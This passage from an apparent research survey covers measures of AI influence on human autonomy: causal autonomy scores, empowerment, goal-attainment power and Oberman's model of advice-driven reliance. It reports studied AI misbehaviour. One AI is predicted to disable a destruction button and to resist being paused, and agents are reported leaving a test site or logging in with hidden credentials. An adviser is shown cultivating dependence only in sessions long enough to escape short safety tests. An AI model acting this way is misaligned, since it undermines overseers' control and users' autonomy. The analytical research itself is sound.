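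Other pairs of measures agreed much less. Albantakis found no clear correlation between Φ and the measures of informational closure, even though both are supposed to show whether a system is separate from its environment. Networks whose hidden units had no loops between them had a Φ of 0, however well they followed the path. She also measured how much of each action's direct cause lay in the network's hidden units rather than its sensors. This measure didn't correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. In one network, it was high although Φ was 0 and the causal version of A was low.

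Albantakis accepts that two systems with the same behaviour can differ widely in autonomy, because on a causal view autonomy depends on how a system produces its behaviour. This is less of a problem for testing an AI than for ranking agents, because an auditor can compare the same person with and without the AI's influence, which removes many of the differences in internal wiring. But the auditor must still choose between measures, and one could rise while another falls when the AI intervenes.

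### Making the interventions

Causal measures are practical for small artificial agents, because an experimenter can set every variable and read the result, but testing quickly takes too long as systems grow. A system and an environment with ten yes-or-no variables each have 1,048,576 joint states together. Testing each state 100 times would take about four months at ten tests a second. Integrated information also requires comparing many cuts and many candidate sets. LuValle and colleagues use single flips, which require far fewer tests, only twenty in any one situation here, but describe only the situations the experimenter tries.

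Another option is to train a model on recordings and intervene on the model. Yang and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper with a small simulated network, and the trained model's scores closely followed the true ones. However, their training data gave every input state equal probability, which real recordings rarely do. In recordings of the restored agent, the bit and the copy never differ at the start of a step. A model trained on these recordings would have to extrapolate to cases where they do, and the result would determine whether the agent looked restored or watched. In their 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues apply the method to a model that forecasts air pollution. They say their main aim is to interpret such models, not to infer causes directly from observations.

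Nobody can set a person's entire mental state at random, and trying to would be a much worse violation than most of the violations the test is meant to detect. In a more realistic experiment, the auditor would randomise only the AI's actions and measure how much they add to a prediction of the person's next state. This is nC with the environment set by experiment. For the one-bit agent, with attacks at their usual rate, it gives 1 bit for the restored and persuaded agents, 0.469 for the unguarded agent, and 0 for the self-guarded and watched agents.

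That experiment measures the AI's influence but not the person's own contribution. If someone's earlier state predicts their later one, something unrecorded, such as a friend's advice or an illness, may have shaped both.

Randomising the AI can also do harm. If an experimenter puts the wrong value in the restored agent's copy, the AI will write it into the agent, and the original bit may be lost. The experiment is hardest to run where someone depends on the AI to stay alive. For example, nobody could responsibly randomise the doses chosen by an AI that controls a patient's insulin pump. It is easiest where the AI's influence is mild, as when an auditor randomises which of two reasonable suggestions an assistant makes to someone who has agreed to take part.

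## Empowerment: how many outcomes an agent's actions can select

In most versions of the example so far, the one-bit agent has had no decisions to make. Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect what happens if it chose to. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of control that does not depend on what the agent wants.

### Counting outcomes on a grid

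Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations, over a stated number of steps. For an agent in situation s that takes n actions,

Empowerment(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ | s)

Here Oₙ is what the agent observes after its last action, and the maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions. The score therefore describes what the agent could do. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) stresses that the pattern of actions that achieves this maximum is not the agent's actual behaviour. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), an introduction to the subject, describes empowerment as a combined measure of influence and observation, so changes the agent can never detect don't raise its score.

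Suppose an agent lives on a grid of three by three cells and can see which cell it is in. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays put, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. When every action has a certain result, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes:

| Steps | Starting in the centre | Starting in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
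| 2 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| 3 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 8 cells, 3 bits |
| 4 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |

In the corner, three of the five actions leave the agent in place, because it can stay put or bump into either wall. If it picked evenly among the five, its actions would transmit only 1.37 bits. To reach 1.58 bits, it has to pick those three less often, so that it is equally likely to end up in each reachable cell. If immovable blocks fill the two neighbouring cells, its empowerment is 0.

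Noise lowers the score too. The mouse on ice, which slips one time in four, has an empowerment of only 0.189 bits.

A measure of empowerment detects some harms that leakage scores miss. If someone encloses your house in concrete while you are inside, your empowerment falls because you can reach far fewer places. Measured over a long enough horizon, it also falls if an AI empties the local supermarkets.

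### Preserving the bit or preserving the choice

Suppose the one-bit agent can now write a 0 or a 1 at the start of each step. Any attack comes after the agent writes, and the agent observes its bit at the end of the step. A new version, the shielded agent, has an AI that blocks attacks and does nothing else.

| Version | What happens to the chosen bit | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | An attack flips it with probability 0.1 | 0.531 bits |
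| Self-guarded | The agent repels attacks, so it stays | 1 bit |
| Restored | The AI replaces it with the original bit | 0 |
| Shielded | The AI blocks attacks, so it stays | 1 bit |
| Watched | It stays, and the AI copies it | 1 bit |

The restored agent had perfect scores for infiltration and A*, but it now has the lowest score in the table because its choice doesn't affect the result.

An AI told to preserve the agent's state would therefore conflict with one told to preserve its freedom. To guarantee that the bit always matches the original, the first AI must prevent the agent's writes from affecting the next bit, which leaves the agent with an empowerment of 0. If the self-guarded agent chooses its bit by coin toss, the bit matches the original only half the time, so a preservation score would count half of the agent's decisions as damage. Similarly, an assistant might protect a person's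 savings plan from fraud by reversing every later change, including the owner's own.

Occasional restoration also reduces empowerment. Suppose an AI blocks every attack but also writes the original bit back at random in half of the steps. The agent can still reliably keep the original, but an attempt to change it works only half the time. Its empowerment is 0.322 bits, which is less than it had without the AI. The two are equal when the AI writes back the original in about 27% of steps.

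The damage occurs because the copy is out of date. The agent would keep 1 bit of empowerment if the AI made a new copy after each choice and used it to undo attacks, or if the AI only blocked attacks. In both cases, the AI would have to distinguish an attack from a change of mind. We also couldn't tell from either perfect score that the agent's empowerment would drop to 0.531 bits if the AI withdrew.

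The watched agent's score shows that privacy has no effect on empowerment. The persuaded agent's score depends on what counts as an action. If the agent could ignore the AI's messages but never does, it has 1 bit of empowerment. If it cannot avoid adopting them, it has 0 bits. A recording of its behaviour would look the same in both cases.

### Assistants that raise a person's empowerment

An AI can try to increase somebody else's empowerment instead of its own. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed this as part of a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the proposal as combining three rules of thumb that need no human language. One keeps the person's empowerment high, and another concerns how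 far the person's actions can affect the robot.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea in experiments. Most assistants of the time tried to infer what a person wanted, and could do harm when they guessed wrong. The paper gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only B. A robot that raises the person's empowerment would open both B and C. Opening A or D would not raise it further, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

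The first test used a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person on all four sides. The robot could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. In all 100 trials, the empowerment robot enabled the person to reach the goal, in an average of 4.8 steps. A robot that inferred the goal from two candidates also always succeeded when the true goal was one of them, and was faster, at 2.57 steps. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was not a candidate, and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. In the failures, the robot put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new information, so neither of them moved again.

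In the second experiment, 20 people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot shared the controls but could not see the flags. One version of the copilot received a reward for successful landings. The other also received a small bonus for the player's empowerment, which Du and colleagues approximated by simulating ten random futures and measuring how widely the lander's final positions varied. Each person played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it.

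The copilot with the bonus learned to slow and steady the craft without being told to. Players agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher on average, 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions asked. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and kept the craft hovering, where it could still go almost anywhere.

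Measuring the spread of random futures works poorly in more complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses effective empowerment instead, the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and a state some random number of steps later. This definition drops the maximum, so an assistant can learn effective empowerment from ordinary behaviour. The paper also proves that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward people achieve if their rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, every state is reachable, and the horizon is long enough. The first condition is strong, because most people care about very few of the states the world could be in.

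Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 when the assistant moved at random, 39.2 when it tried to infer the partner's rewards, and 5.1 when it used the method from *AvE*. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the advantage over random moves was smaller, 8.4 against 6.0. The results show that the new estimate scales better than the old one, but the assistant was not tested with real people.

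### Language models

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming assistants that suggest the next piece of code. They reasoned that a programmer who writes predictable code is exercising little choice, so they trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make. To build the training examples, they picked random points in existing programs and had a language model estimate how likely the following text was. The assistant learned to suggest the longest stretch of text whose total probability stayed above a threshold. This method required no feedback from programmers and no guess about what they were trying to build.

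Ellis and colleagues tested their assistant on 554 competition problems, with another language model playing the programmer. They compared it with untrained models and with models trained to make suggestions of fixed or random length. The simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems with the smallest of the three assistant models they trained as with the best alternative.

The researchers then recruited 18 people, who each tried a Python problem alone and then with two assistants, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same model without the training, and each of its suggestions was limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text).

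| | Empowerment assistant | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People clearly preferred the empowerment assistant, but the study doesn't show that empowerment was the reason. That assistant interrupted less often and made shorter suggestions, which people might have liked from any assistant. The experiments also used very different thresholds. In the simulations, the assistant learned from stretches with a probability of at least about 80%, while in the human study the threshold was about 6%, which participants in a pilot had tended to prefer. A threshold that low lets the assistant make some fairly uncertain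 choices for the programmer.

Empowerment can also measure how much control an AI has. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated the effective empowerment of AI agents that browse websites and use software tools. They expected this estimate to track general ability without anyone writing test tasks. On three of the four kinds of website they tried, it correlated strongly with the agents' success (rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94). On the fourth, a shopping site, they found no relationship, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

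The exceptions are useful to an auditor. On a copy of Reddit, one model did badly at the tasks but scored well on empowerment because it left the test site and browsed the real internet in 40% of its attempts. In a customer-service test that every model nearly always failed, the smallest models scored highest. They invented many different invalid commands and got back many different error messages, which counted as control over what happened next.

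Song and colleagues also hid a username and password on a website, and an agent based on GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Its estimated empowerment was higher when it typed valid credentials (0.268 bits) than invalid ones (−0.094 bits). They suggest using such jumps to detect an AI gaining more access than its developers intended. This seems promising because nobody has to list the dangerous actions in advance. But wandering and error messages can also raise the score, so an auditor would have to allow for them.

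### Effects on bystanders

Each of these assistants helped one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander, who shares the space but whom the assistant isn't trying to help. They generated 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. In each layout, they trained one assistant to raise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal. They compared the bystander's empowerment, measured over three steps, with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often the trained assistants lowered it.

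| What the assistant could do | Raising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had reason to harm the bystander. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because moving it wouldn't have helped the user. The assistants that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues think these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment assistants had less reason to freeze anyone, because their estimates already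 assumed that the bystander would move at random.

These percentages come from small, crowded grids. The program that generated the layouts was designed to start the user where boxes could trap them, so the assistant often had to rearrange a tight space. The assistant's abilities and its objective both made a large difference, which suggests that sharing space doesn't inevitably cause the harm.

One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved less. They gave the two people equal weight and acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do. The theory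 is also incomplete, because the standard formula for empowerment does not extend directly to agents who affect one another (*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, 2026).

In a boundary test, an auditor therefore has to check other people's empowerment as well as the user's, because an AI could get a perfect score for its user by taking options away from everybody else.

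### Options nobody wants

More options are not always better. Song and colleagues point out that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how badly an assistant can be misled if it assumes that more options are better. In their example, a person has three steps to reach any of four goals. The assistant can either make the goals reachable, or block them and unlock seven switches that affect nothing the person wants.

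With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each of three steps, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With real help, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or never reach any, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore choose the board. It would make the same choice if only final results counted, because the board can end up in 64 settings (6 bits) while real help leads to five results (2.32 bits).

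The same problem affects choices that close off other choices. Suppose the self-guarded agent has a third action, which sets its bit to 1 and locks it permanently. If the agent can see whether the lock is on, it has three possible outcomes and an empowerment of 1.58 bits. Once it uses the lock, its empowerment is 0 from then on. If the agent would lock its bit straight away, its empowerment over ten steps would total 1.58 bits. Disabling the lock would raise the total to 10 bits, so an AI that maximised total empowerment would take away the choice the agent wanted to make. Myers and colleagues give the example of parents, who have fewer options for where to go on holiday, though nobody wants an AI to stop people from having children.

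One reply is that empowerment should be only part of an assistant's objective. Du and colleagues gave it a small weight and suggested combining it with goal inference when the person's goal is clear. Another reply is that useful and useless options often occur together. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments and ranked the states in each by empowerment and by a score based on whether people could reach their goals. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58. However, every outcome in these environments was something a person might want, so the test excluded useless switches.

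The problem is milder for an auditor who only looks for sudden falls in empowerment. But an AI could hide a fall by adding trivial options, for example by locking someone's front door and giving them a thousand new settings for the lights. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) addresses this by replacing empowerment with a score based on the goals a person can reach.

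### Horizons, sensors and habits

An auditor who computes empowerment has to choose how far ahead to look. On the three-by-three grid, the centre has higher empowerment than a corner over one step, but no higher over four. With a short horizon, the auditor misses traps that close later, while with a long one, the auditor may treat a serious delay as harmless because the person eventually reaches the same outcome. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues add up the score over a whole episode, which reveals a trap once the person comes close to it. Myers and colleagues sample a random future step, which avoids a sharp cut-off, but someone still has to decide how quickly later steps lose weight.

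The auditor must also decide which outcomes count as different. If the agent at the centre of the grid could see only which row it was in, its one-step empowerment would fall from 2.32 bits to 1.58, though it could move exactly as before. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that for continuous quantities the score can depend on the resolution of the measurements, and can become infinite if there is no noise. A person who could set and read a dimmer switch with perfect precision would have infinite empowerment, even if the brightness of the light hardly mattered to them. Restricting the observations to things that matter to people would fix this, but the auditor would then need a list of those things, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

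People also fail to use many of the options they have. Suppose an attacker always flips the bit an agent writes. The agent's empowerment is still 1 bit, because it could get either result by writing the opposite. But if it doesn't know about the attacker, it gets the wrong result at every step. Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment doesn't account for such limits on human reasoning.

*Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. If the restored agent doesn't know about the AI, it has 1 bit of subjective empowerment and no objective empowerment. A large gap between the two might be a warning sign, although measuring it would require knowing what people believe about their own control.

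Effective empowerment reflects people's limits because it is calculated from their actual behaviour, but it gives settled habits a low score. A self-guarded agent that always writes 1 has an effective empowerment of 0, and one that chooses by coin toss has 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly point out that when people pursue a goal in a fixed way, their actions provide no further information once you know the goal. An assistant trained to maximise someone's effective empowerment could therefore raise it by making their behaviour more erratic.

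Even an accurate empowerment score may not show how much power a person has lost. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) rejects empowerment for this purpose because the difference between two empowerment scores isn't the gap between what a person could have achieved and what they did achieve.

### Estimation in large worlds

In a small world with known rules, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes the exact capacity by finding the best way of choosing actions. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, because the auditor needs to know the probable results of every possible sequence of actions. An agent with five actions has 9,765,625 possible sequences over ten steps.

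Researchers therefore use substitutes, which can differ a lot from the original definition. The bonus in *Lunar Lander* measured how widely the craft's positions varied, whether or not the player's actions caused the variation. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues varied only a person's first action, treated each option as equally likely, and assumed that everyone, including the assistant, moved at random afterwards. Their estimate therefore mainly reflects how open the layout is, and might not detect an assistant that reliably steps into someone's way. Ellis and colleagues estimated only an upper limit on the programmer's empowerment, based on the probability of a single piece of text, and called this a rough approximation.

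Song and colleagues checked their estimates most carefully. They trained a neural network to tell which future states followed from an action and which came from other recordings, then calculated the score from the network's output. In two simple games where they could also compute the score directly, the estimated and direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94. Their method stayed accurate when they described the same situation in different words, with a typical error on a grid of 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 for a method that counted every new wording as a new state.

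Nobody can check the estimates for real websites in this way. The estimate of −0.094 bits for invalid passwords shows that they can be wrong, because the true value can't be negative. If an auditor found that an AI had lowered someone's empowerment by a tenth of a bit, they would have trouble telling whether the drop was real or an error in the estimate.

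## Power to reach goals, with the AI's help and against its will

Empowerment counts the outcomes a person can choose between, whether or not anybody would want them. Two measures from 2026 take goals into account. Goal-attainment power, from Heitzig and Potham, scores how many possible goals a person could reach, and how reliably, given how the AI actually behaves. Guaranteed power, from Oberman, scores what a person can still secure whatever the AI says. Someone with a loyal AI assistant she can't do without may have high goal-attainment power but very little guaranteed power.

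### Scoring the goals a person could reach

For Heitzig and Potham, a goal is a set of states of the world in which a person has what she wants. For each possible goal g, they ask how likely she would be to reach it if she were trying to. The answer, called capability, depends on the AI's policy and on a model of how people behave. It also includes a discount γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay:

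C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in state s

C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, if it doesn't

With γ = 0.99, a goal she is certain to reach in ten steps has a capability of 0.904. A goal she can't reach has a capability of 0. Her individual power combines all the capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

If she can reach any one of k goals immediately and with certainty, her power is log₂ k bits. Heitzig and Potham give the AI no beliefs about which goal she has, because they think people's goals change too much to infer reliably.

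The formula for I follows from a list of axioms. The main ones are:

- Only the capabilities matter, not what the goals are called, and raising any capability raises power.
- Adding a goal the person cannot reach changes nothing.
- Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. This forces ζ to be greater than 1.
- Discounting every capability by the same factor never changes which of two situations gives more power. This is why the formula uses a power of C.
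- If someone's life divides into two unrelated parts, her power is the sum of her power in each. This is why the formula uses a logarithm.

The third axiom expresses a preference for reliability. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, while another can aim for any of four outcomes but succeeds only half the time. With ζ = 1, both have 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2, the person with two certain outcomes still has 1 bit, and the other has 0.

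Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, mainly because of a symmetry. Someone who can pick any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits. If chance picks evenly among the k outcomes whatever she does, she has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits, which is −log₂ k when ζ = 2. This symmetry is little evidence of how much reliability people want. The capability formula is also partly a choice, since their axioms allow others and they took the simplest.

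For the one-bit agent that writes its own bit, there are two goals, ending the step with a 0 and ending it with a 1. With ζ = 2 and no discount within the step, the scores are:

| Version | Capability for each goal | Goal-attainment power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-guarded, shielded or watched | 1 and 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Unguarded | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.696 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Restored | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
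| Secretly reversed | 0 and 0 | none | 1 bit |

The last version is the agent discussed earlier, which doesn't know that an attacker flips every bit it writes. Empowerment doesn't detect this harm, but goal-attainment power does because it uses a model of what the agent would really do. Goal-attainment power still doesn't account for privacy, so the watched agent scores as well as the self-guarded one.

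Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the problem with the reversed agent is general. No measure that stays the same when the goals are relabelled can distinguish a working interface from a sabotaged one. One such measure is goal revelation, which they define as the number of bits an observer learns about someone's goal by watching what happens. In one of their examples, a person with two possible goals reaches the one she wants 90% of the time. They then swap the controls, so that pursuing either goal leads to the other. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both cases, although after the swap she never gets what she wants.

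They also prove that high goal-attainment power guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation, and that goal revelation can never exceed empowerment. High empowerment does not guarantee high goal revelation, however, and high goal revelation does not guarantee high goal-attainment power. In 50,000 random situations where every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped any controls, the situation with the most empowerment in its group also had the most goal revelation only 57.8% of the time.

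### Adding up people

An AI affects many people, so Heitzig and Potham combine their scores:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over everyone

The setting ξ controls how strongly the formula favours people with little power. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people each have 1 bit of power, meaning a choice between two things. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If the AI takes the choice away from one of them, that person's term rises to 1, and P stays below 0 however much power the other person has.

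This protection for a person's last choice is weaker than it looks. If ξ = 1 and three people each have two options, the AI can make up for leaving one person with a single option by giving each of the others more than four. To rule out such a trade when a million others benefit, ξ would have to be about 20. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may already seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

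They then combine P over time and over uncertain futures into a long-term score that the AI tries to raise. The score favours steady power over uneven power and safe prospects over risky ones. They also mention using the scores as a limit instead. The AI would help its current user but take only actions that it does not expect to push everyone's long-term power below today's level. That version is closer to a rule about boundaries, because it restricts the AI's actions and leaves its purpose open.

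### Menus, confirmations and off switches

Heitzig and Potham study an AI that maximises the score softly, favouring better actions without always taking the best one. If one action leads to 1 more bit of long-term power than another, the AI might be twice as likely to choose it. They expect the score to miss some aspects of power, and full maximisation could drive those to extremes. They work out what their AI would do in several small situations.

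An AI that maximised empowerment would offer a person as many options as possible. But goal-attainment power eventually falls as a menu grows, because people make more mistakes. The number of options that maximises this power is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. If she picks correctly nine times in ten when there are two options, then e^β = 9. With ζ = 2, the recommended value, the AI would offer her eight options, and she would get the one she wanted only 56% of the time. With ζ = 5, it would offer two. Many people would probably find the menus at the recommended value too long.

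**Confirmation.** Suppose a person wants the AI to do either A or B, and makes a mistake one time in ten when she gives or confirms an order. If she fails to confirm, the process starts again. With γ = 0.99, her capability is 0.891 if the AI acts at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. The best procedure therefore has two rounds, the order and one confirmation. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the same case as asking back twice. The AI obeys in the end, because otherwise she could reach neither goal.

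**Commitments.** The AI will generally make binding promises about how it will respond to people, because they can plan better when they know what it will do. In the 2025 version, the AI assumes that people expect the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. It uses that assumption only to predict what people will do, and the power score still depends on the AI's real policy.

**Pausing and destroying the AI.** Heitzig and Potham conclude that, for most parameter settings, the AI would disable a button that destroys it but would leave a pause button working unless pauses were too likely or reduced the person's power too much. A pause reduces her power temporarily, whereas destroying the AI reduces it permanently. In their numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI running and 90 without it. The AI keeps the pause button if it expects her to want a pause in fewer than about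 one in eleven steps.

That figure seems to rest on a slip in the proof. Under the paper's definition of long-term power, the calculation should use 2^(−y) for y bits when the settings for inequality are 1, but the proof uses 1/y. With the exponential, the AI would keep the pause button only if it expected a pause in fewer than about one step in a thousand. If she lost 3 bits instead of 10 when the AI stopped, the limit would be about one step in seven. So the AI becomes less willing to let people pause it as they rely on it more, and the effect is much stronger than in the published example.

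Heitzig and Potham expect other behaviour that would also worry an auditor. The AI might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them coordinate and reach more goals. It might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure these effects are bad, since the AI would cause them only when doing so raised total human power. But they do suggest a penalty on the gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI believes about them.

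The only experiment is in the 2025 paper. A simulated person stood behind a locked door in a small grid, and a robot learned to increase the person's power, where every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without the robot guessing the person's goal. The experiment doesn't test the predictions about menus, confirmations or off switches.

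### Advice that changes how much people follow it

Oberman argues that an AI that can only give advice is safe in a single exchange, because the user can ignore it, but may stop being safe over a long relationship. For example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right, and stops checking. A year later she follows every turn and could not find the route alone, although her goals have never changed.

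His model has two equations. In the first, x is the present state of the world and x′ the next one:

x′ ~ (1 − ε) T₀(x) + ε D(x, m)

With probability 1 − ε, the person does what she would have done anyway, and T₀ gives the results. With probability ε, she does what the AI's message m directs, and D gives the results. The influence coefficient ε is therefore the fraction of her behaviour that follows the advice. The second equation describes how it changes:

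ε′ = (1 − δ) ε + η(m) (1 − ε)

Reliance ε fades at a rate δ and grows by η(1 − ε), where η depends on the message and is high for flattering or habit-forming ones. The factor (1 − ε) keeps reliance from going above 1. If every message has η = 0.1 and δ is 0, ε goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and approaches 1. If δ is 0.05 instead, ε levels off at two thirds.

Oberman calls the second equation "deliberately a caricature". A real person may trust an assistant about traffic but not about money, and her trust presumably depends on whether the advice is any good, which the equation leaves out. His argument relies on the AI's own messages changing ε, so a measurement taken on release day may soon be out of date.

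### What a person can secure against the worst messages

To define power, Oberman imagines a game. The person chooses a plan to get as much as possible of what she values, and the AI then chooses the messages that hurt her most:

W(x, ε) = max over her plans, min over the AI's messages, of the value she gets

The influence coefficient stays fixed during the game. Her guaranteed power is the collection of these values, one for each set of preferences she might have. This avoids having to decide which preferences are likely, but some situations can't be ranked against each other. For example, a rich person who can't leave the house is better off under some preferences, and a poor person who can travel is better off under others.

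The worst case in this definition comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which Philip Pettit revived. In that tradition, people are unfree if somebody has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to AI and explains that people have republican liberty when they hold a kind of "antipower", meaning reciprocal power over those who govern their lives. Oberman's formula measures how much a person could keep if the AI turned against her, but not whether she could hold the AI to account.

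Suppose the one-bit agent wants a particular bit. It writes that bit with probability 1 − ε and otherwise writes whatever the AI recommends. The worst AI always recommends the other bit, so the agent can guarantee success only with probability 1 − ε. If the AI instead always recommends the bit the agent wants, the agent succeeds at every step, but the probability it can guarantee is still 1 − ε.

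Oberman proves that guaranteed power never rises as ε rises, whatever the person values. The proof assumes that for anything the person could do herself, the AI can send messages that recommend exactly that, with the same results. He calls this the echo assumption. It lets an AI with more influence imitate one with less. For example, an AI with ε = 0.5 can get the same results as an AI with ε = 0.2 by sending that AI's harmful messages two fifths of the time and otherwise telling the person to carry on with her own plan. The more influential AI can therefore do at least as much damage.

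The echo assumption is realistic for a language model, which can write almost any short text, but it fails for an adviser with a restricted set of messages. For example, if a navigation device could only recommend one excellent route, following it more often might raise what the driver can guarantee. Restricting what an AI can say may therefore be a safeguard, but only if somebody can check every permitted message.

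He also gives an upper limit on the damage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per round and γ is the discount, the guarantee falls by at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and a 5% influence on each decision (ε = 0.05), it could fall by up to 5 out of a maximum of 10, since one bad turn may affect every later round.

The model assumes that a person ignores the advice completely when she isn't following it. Real people also use advice without following it. A driver told to leave the motorway may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose another way round. Oberman shows that someone who uses advice this way can guarantee at least as much as the person in his model. He leaves open whether such a person's guarantee always falls as ε rises.

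### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

An AI can make users more reliant on it without wanting power. In Oberman's model, the AI seeks only the user's approval, and users who already rely on it approve of the same answer more. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that encourages dependence. The less useful answer lowers approval now but raises it slightly in every later round.

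In his example, cultivating reliance costs 0.1 units of approval and raises ε by 0.01 when reliance starts at 0. Each later round is worth 95% of the one before, and the user's reliance goes back to 0 at the end of the session. Cultivating in the first round then brings in a total of:

- 0.0973 units over a session of fifteen rounds, which is less than the cost;
- 0.1020 units over a session of sixteen rounds, which is more.

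The best adviser therefore cultivates reliance in sixteen-round sessions but never in fifteen-round ones, even though its reward and abilities are the same in both. A system could pass a safety test that uses short conversations and still cultivate reliance in longer ones.

The extra round does little harm in itself, because one round of cultivation raises reliance by only a percentage point. The effect is much larger if nothing resets the relationship. With the same numbers, the adviser would cultivate for 64 rounds, until the user followed its advice about 47% of the time, and then stop. If it valued each round at 99% of the one before, it would continue until the user followed its advice about 90% of the time. Oberman chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them in people, so the sixteen-round threshold is not a recommendation for real products.

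### The loss index and three safeguards

Oberman measures the total loss by comparing what the person could have achieved alone at the start with what she can now expect, judged by her original preferences. The loss has three parts:

loss = displacement + channel − benevolence credit

Displacement is the harm already done to her situation, such as money spent or a job given up. The channel term is the difference between what she could now achieve alone and what she can guarantee while the AI has influence ε. The benevolence credit is how much better the AI's actual messages are than the worst possible ones.

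For the one-bit agent with ε = 0.3, displacement is 0 because nothing carries over between steps. The channel term is 0.3 per step. A hostile AI gets no credit, so the loss is 0.3. An AI that always recommends what the agent wants gets a credit of 0.3, so the loss is 0. An auditor should report the parts separately, because the total alone doesn't show the agent's dependence on the AI.

Oberman uses the parts to compare three safeguards:

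| Safeguard | Channel loss | Displacement | Incentive to cultivate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check influence once, at release | Not limited | Not limited | Remains |
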